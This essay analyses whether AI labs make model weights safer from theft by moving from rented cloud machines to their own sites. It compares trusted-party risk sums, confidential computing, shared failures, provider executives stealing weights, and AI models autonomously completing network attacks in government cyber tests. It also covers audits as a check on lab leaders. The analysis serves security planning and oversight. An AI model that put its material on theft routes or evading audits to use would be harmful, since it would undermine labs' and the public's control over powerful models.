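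The headcounts are the midpoints of two ranges in Habryka's *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, 2,000 to 3,000 for the provider and 50 to 100 for the lab. Habryka was estimating how many people a footnote exempted, so these figures are only a convenient starting point. Staff at the lab's own site are assumed to pose five times the risk of the provider's staff because nearly every machine they touch holds the lab's files, and a new team's checks are likely to be less reliable.

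| Arrangement | Groups included | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented | Provider, lab | 0.100 |
| Lab-controlled, with no copies elsewhere | Lab, site staff, remaining outsiders | 0.092 |
| Lab-controlled, with serving copies still at the provider | All four | 0.117 |

Moving from rented machines to the lab's own site cuts the number of trusted parties from 2,575 to 575, or 78 percent, but cuts the risk by only 8 percent. Three-quarters of the risk on rented machines comes from the lab's own 75 people, whom the lab still has to trust after the move. If stricter approval rules halved the risk from each of them, the lab would reduce its total risk by 0.0375, nearly five times the reduction from moving, and it could do this while still using rented machines.

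The benefit of the move disappears if the site's staff average more than about 0.000077 each, since (0.100 − 0.075 − 0.002) / 300 = 0.0000767, or if fewer than 1,700 of the provider's people can reach the weights. Habryka later guessed that the number of people with both opportunity and motive was in the hundreds, or even the tens.

The provider's risk per person matters just as much, and no published data establish it. If it were ten times higher, renting would come to 0.325 and the lab should clearly move. Renting would come to only 0.0775 if the risk per person were a tenth as high, and moving would then increase the risk of theft. Years without a known theft wouldn't settle the question either. If five labs each faced a yearly risk of 9.5 percent, there would still be about a 22 percent chance that none would have a theft in three years, and some thefts might go unnoticed.

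The example may understate the case for lab-controlled sites. It gives the 75 lab staff the same risk in both places, but control of the network may let the lab make theft harder for them too. If a hardware egress limit at the new site halved their risk, the total there would drop to 0.0545. That reduction would be a much stronger reason to move than the shorter list of people, but it depends on the lab installing the limit and keeping it low. A tenant can get part of this benefit with a software limit.

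### Renting with the operator shut out

The lab could instead keep renting and use hardware that makes the weights unreadable to most of the provider's staff. Assume that 2,100 of the 2,500 lose every route to the weights, and that the other 400, mostly technicians, executives and people who sign firmware, keep their 0.00001. Assume too that the lab needs five more people to manage the keys, at 0.001 each like its other insiders. The sum is then

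400 × 0.00001 + 80 × 0.001 = 0.084,

which is lower than for the lab's own site.

The protection might fail. If a failure only put the 2,100 people back on the list, a 10 percent annual chance of failure would raise the sum to about 0.086. That chance would have to reach about 38 percent for the lab's own site to have the lower sum. The calculation understates the damage from a flaw that outsiders could also exploit.

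The lab could use the same hardware at its own site. If only 60 of the 300 site staff could then still access the weights, the sum would be 0.085, almost the same as for renting. On these assumptions, the hardware matters more than who runs the building.

Amazon already advertises something like this for other companies' models. It says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models run on Bedrock, its cloud service for using AI models, with "zero operator access at the chip" (Amazon, 2026). This is a vendor's description, and Amazon doesn't specify there whether the protection would stop someone who opened a server. The hardware is also far better suited to serving models than to training them, so a lab that rents for both can't apply the figure of 0.084 to all its machines.

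### Every copy counts

The third total in the example, 0.117, is worse than the total for renting alone, because a lab that trains a model at its own site and serves it from a provider's machines adds 500 people to those it must trust without removing any.

Deleting copies promptly helps. Suppose a model spends the first half of the year only at the lab's site and the second half only at the provider. The year's sum is 0.046 + 0.050 = 0.096, slightly better than renting throughout. If the lab keeps its own copy after release, the sum rises to 0.046 + 0.0585, or about 0.105, slightly worse than renting throughout.

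Each extra provider brings its own staff, so with three providers like the one in the example, the sum is 0.075 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.150. Dropping one of the three would lower the sum by 0.025, about three times as much as moving to the lab's own site would. Providers also differ in security. When Microsoft began offering Claude in November 2025, Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that its data centers were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's, and that a wider range of attackers could therefore reach the weights.

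### Where the labs serve their models

In late 2026, outside providers still ran machines that served the strongest public models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Identifying who runs a model takes some care, because a cloud company may sell access to it without holding a copy.

Microsoft's Foundry, for example, is a service for using AI models through its Azure cloud. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Claude models, including Opus 5.5, can run on Azure's machines, but the most capable ones, Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, run only on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure. Microsoft (2026) also lists Fable 5.2 as "Hosted on Anthropic". Habryka had inferred from Claude's arrival on Foundry that its weights were in Microsoft's data centers. By late 2026 this was true of Opus 5.5 but apparently not of Fable 5.2.

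"Anthropic infrastructure" can include machines that another company runs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service on "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" that runs the models on AWS's machines. Anthropic operates the serving software there, which removes some AWS staff from the list of trusted parties, but AWS still runs the hardware. On Bedrock, AWS operates the serving software as well. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 both ways, and the two services use separate pools of machines, so each presumably needs its own copies of the weights.

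Google also operates a Claude service itself. In early November, Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 among its models. The recommended setting sends each request to any region with spare capacity. Customers can restrict requests for the newer models to the United States or the European Union, but not to a single region. A region needs a copy of a model's weights to answer requests, so the weights are probably in several regions.

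OpenAI's models have spread in the same way. GPT-6 Astra became available on Bedrock on September 8, and Moneypenny's *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) announced it for Microsoft's service two weeks later. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI, Bedrock and Azure for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that developers could use Astra and its other frontier models on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes how requests to the older GPT-5.6 models automatically go to several regions.

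| Service | Strongest model listed | Who operates the serving software | Whose machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | AWS |
| Claude on Bedrock | Claude Fable 5.1 or newer | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Claude Mythos 5.1 (early November) | Google | Google |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Microsoft |
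| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Anthropic's "infrastructure", which may be rented |
| OpenAI on Bedrock | GPT-6.2 Astra | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI in Foundry | GPT-6.2 Astra | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The labs' own services also rely on a growing number of providers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* mentions a reported $45 billion deal to rent computing power from another company, Nscale. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Takes All Compute at SpaceX Colossus 1 in Memphis* reports that Anthropic also took the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Memphis for training and serving. Elon Musk controls SpaceX and also runs the rival lab xAI, so SpaceX's leadership has an unusually clear motive to abuse Anthropic's trust.

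For a model as widely available as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, a new lab-controlled site therefore adds trusted parties unless the lab withdraws the model from rented machines. The site can lower the risk only for models held nowhere else, such as unreleased models or those the lab keeps for its own research. Those may be the models most worth protecting, since a thief can't buy access to them. Neither lab has published a list of the models it keeps off rented machines.

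### Failures that happen together

The formula assumes that the parties fail independently, but they often share software, managers and habits. A flaw in a provider's login system can expose the weights even if all 2,500 of its staff are honest and careful. Counting people misses such a flaw, so it needs its own term. If *c* is the yearly chance of a shared failure that exposes the weights, then

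R = 1 − (1 − c) × Π(1 − pᵢ) ≈ c + Σpᵢ.

A lab that moves to its own site replaces the provider's *c* with its own. The reduction of 0.008 in the example disappears if the lab's *c* is more than 0.8 percentage points higher than the provider's. A young operations team could easily do that much worse than an experienced cloud company. It might also do better, because a small system built for one purpose has fewer parts that can fail and attracts fewer general attacks. Copies in several places may still fail together, since the sites may all use the same firmware.

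If a careless culture makes everyone sloppy together, the chance of at least one theft may not rise much above what the average rates predict, but protections that depend on a second person become much weaker. Suppose each of two approvers has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. If they fail independently, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 percent. If one in ten compromises affects both, perhaps because they use the same infected laptop software or obey the same manager, the chance is about 0.1 percent, ten times higher.

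A theft ordered by a provider's leaders is also a shared failure. Habryka guesses that there is a 6 percent chance each year that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider a theft worth the risk, which is more than the full 0.025 that the example assigns to a provider's staff. Even if only half of such plans succeeded, the three providers would together add 0.03.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought this scenario absurd, arguing that Microsoft would lose far more if caught than it could gain, and that its executives would go to prison. Habryka replied that it depended on the chance of getting caught, and pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the enormous risk. He imagined a company where 30 percent of the share price depended on having the best model. Stealing weights would make that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, with a 10 percent chance of being caught.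 The expected gain is then 3 percent of the share price, so the theft pays only if being caught would cost less than 30 percent. This calculation leaves out the executives' fear of prison.

Hodak seems to be right that this is a bad bet for most executives. But a lab can't observe how a provider's executives judge the odds, and 6 percent is one person's guess. A lab should probably list this risk on its own line, with a wide range, instead of dividing it among the provider's employees.

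### Hijacked accounts

AI is making it easier to break in through an honest employee's account. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of AISI's small, weakly defended ranges. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

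Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-monitored data center. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thinks organizations must reassess their defenses now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

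The trend matters at least as much as the single result. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. By May, newer models were ahead of the February trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

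A lab that set its *p*ᵢ values a year ago should therefore raise them. If three-quarters of each person's risk comes from hijacked accounts, as in the earlier vetting example, and better attacks double that part, every sum rises by 75 percent. The sum for renting goes from 0.100 to 0.175, and the sum for the lab's own site goes from 0.092 to 0.161. Renting still has the higher sum, and the gap widens from 0.008 to 0.014.

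Headcount also matters more when attacks are cheap. Attackers who need a skilled team for each attempt can target only a few promising accounts, but at $50 an attempt they can try thousands, and each additional account gives them another chance. This is probably the best new argument for a short list of trusted parties. A large provider can answer that it has more people and better tools to notice attacks, and that defenders can use the same models. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly each side adopts the technology.

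Isolation is a more dependable defense than either, but a lab that moves to its own site loses much of that protection if it lets administrators log in from home.

### The provider as a check on the lab

The calculations include the provider only as a risk, but its staff are also among the few people near the machines whom the lab's leaders can't fire. Suppose those leaders secretly ordered lab staff to copy a model for the leaders' own use, or to keep running one that the board had told them to shut down. At a lab-controlled site, nearly everyone who might notice would work for those leaders. A provider would have its own records of which machines were running, and could switch them off or refuse to help.

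Direct control can also end outside scrutiny. AWS excludes Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, from its standard audit reports and certifications, and tells customers to investigate the service themselves. The same reports can cover Claude on Bedrock, which AWS operates. These audits mostly concern how customers' data is handled, so they would be unlikely to catch a chief executive misusing the weights. Still, if the lab takes over the operator's job, somebody has to arrange new audits.

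There are good reasons to doubt that providers can oversee labs effectively. A provider may see that thousands of chips are busy but not what they are doing, and confidential computing hides even more. A provider that earns billions from a lab also has little incentive to accuse it of wrongdoing, and even less if it owns part of the lab. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic's deal with Microsoft and Nvidia includes up to $15 billion in equity. A provider that competes with the lab might also use oversight as an excuse to look at information it shouldn't see.

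A commenter in Habryka's thread took the argument for outside access much further, saying that if a lab develops dangerous models in secret, weak security at least lets others steal the weights and find out whether the model threatens them. The commenter called this a terrible substitute for proper auditing, but doubted that anything better would arrive soon. They also suggested that companies would spend less on racing ahead if competitors could steal the results. But criminals could steal the same weights for purposes other than auditing.

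A lab can arrange a better check than a provider's presence by giving outside evaluators access to its logs, or by letting an independent organization hold one of the two keys needed to move the weights. The key holder would be another trusted party but could not copy the model alone. However, the lab's leaders have to agree to this limit on their power, while a provider's presence limits them a little without their agreement. If they won't accept a replacement, the comparison should count the loss of the provider as a disadvantage of moving.

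### Judging a lab's claim

Customers, investors and regulators can use the questions below to check a claim that a lab's own site makes its weights safer. Some answers would help a thief, so a lab can reasonably keep them from the public, but it can show them to an independent auditor who publishes a conclusion.

The date of any written promise matters because a lab can later revise it. The policy that Habryka criticized also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has since updated the policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this update the most significant yet.

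| Question | Evidence to ask for | What would weaken the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models does the lab hold only at this site? | A record of every copy of each model, including backups, with deletion dates | A cloud company serves the same model |
| Who runs the control plane? | The employer of everyone with an administrator account, and the operator of the login system | A contractor or cloud company can create accounts |
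| Who could reach the weights before and after the move? | Both lists by job, including people who can request access | The lab counts only people with permission |
| What did the lab compare the site with? | Estimates for renting with confidential computing, and for using fewer providers | The only alternative was ordinary renting |
| How does the lab limit its own staff? | The egress limit, the list of exceptions, and a test of whether one administrator can change either | Senior staff are exempt |
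| What single failure could expose everything? | A review of signing keys, firmware and shared software, plus a recent test attack using current AI models | The last test predates the latest models, or no defenders took part |
| Who outside the lab can check its leaders? | The auditor's contract, including what it may inspect and publish | The chief executive can end the audit or block its findings |
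| Which numbers decide the result? | The assumed risk for each group, with a low and a high value | The site comes out ahead only at one end of the range |
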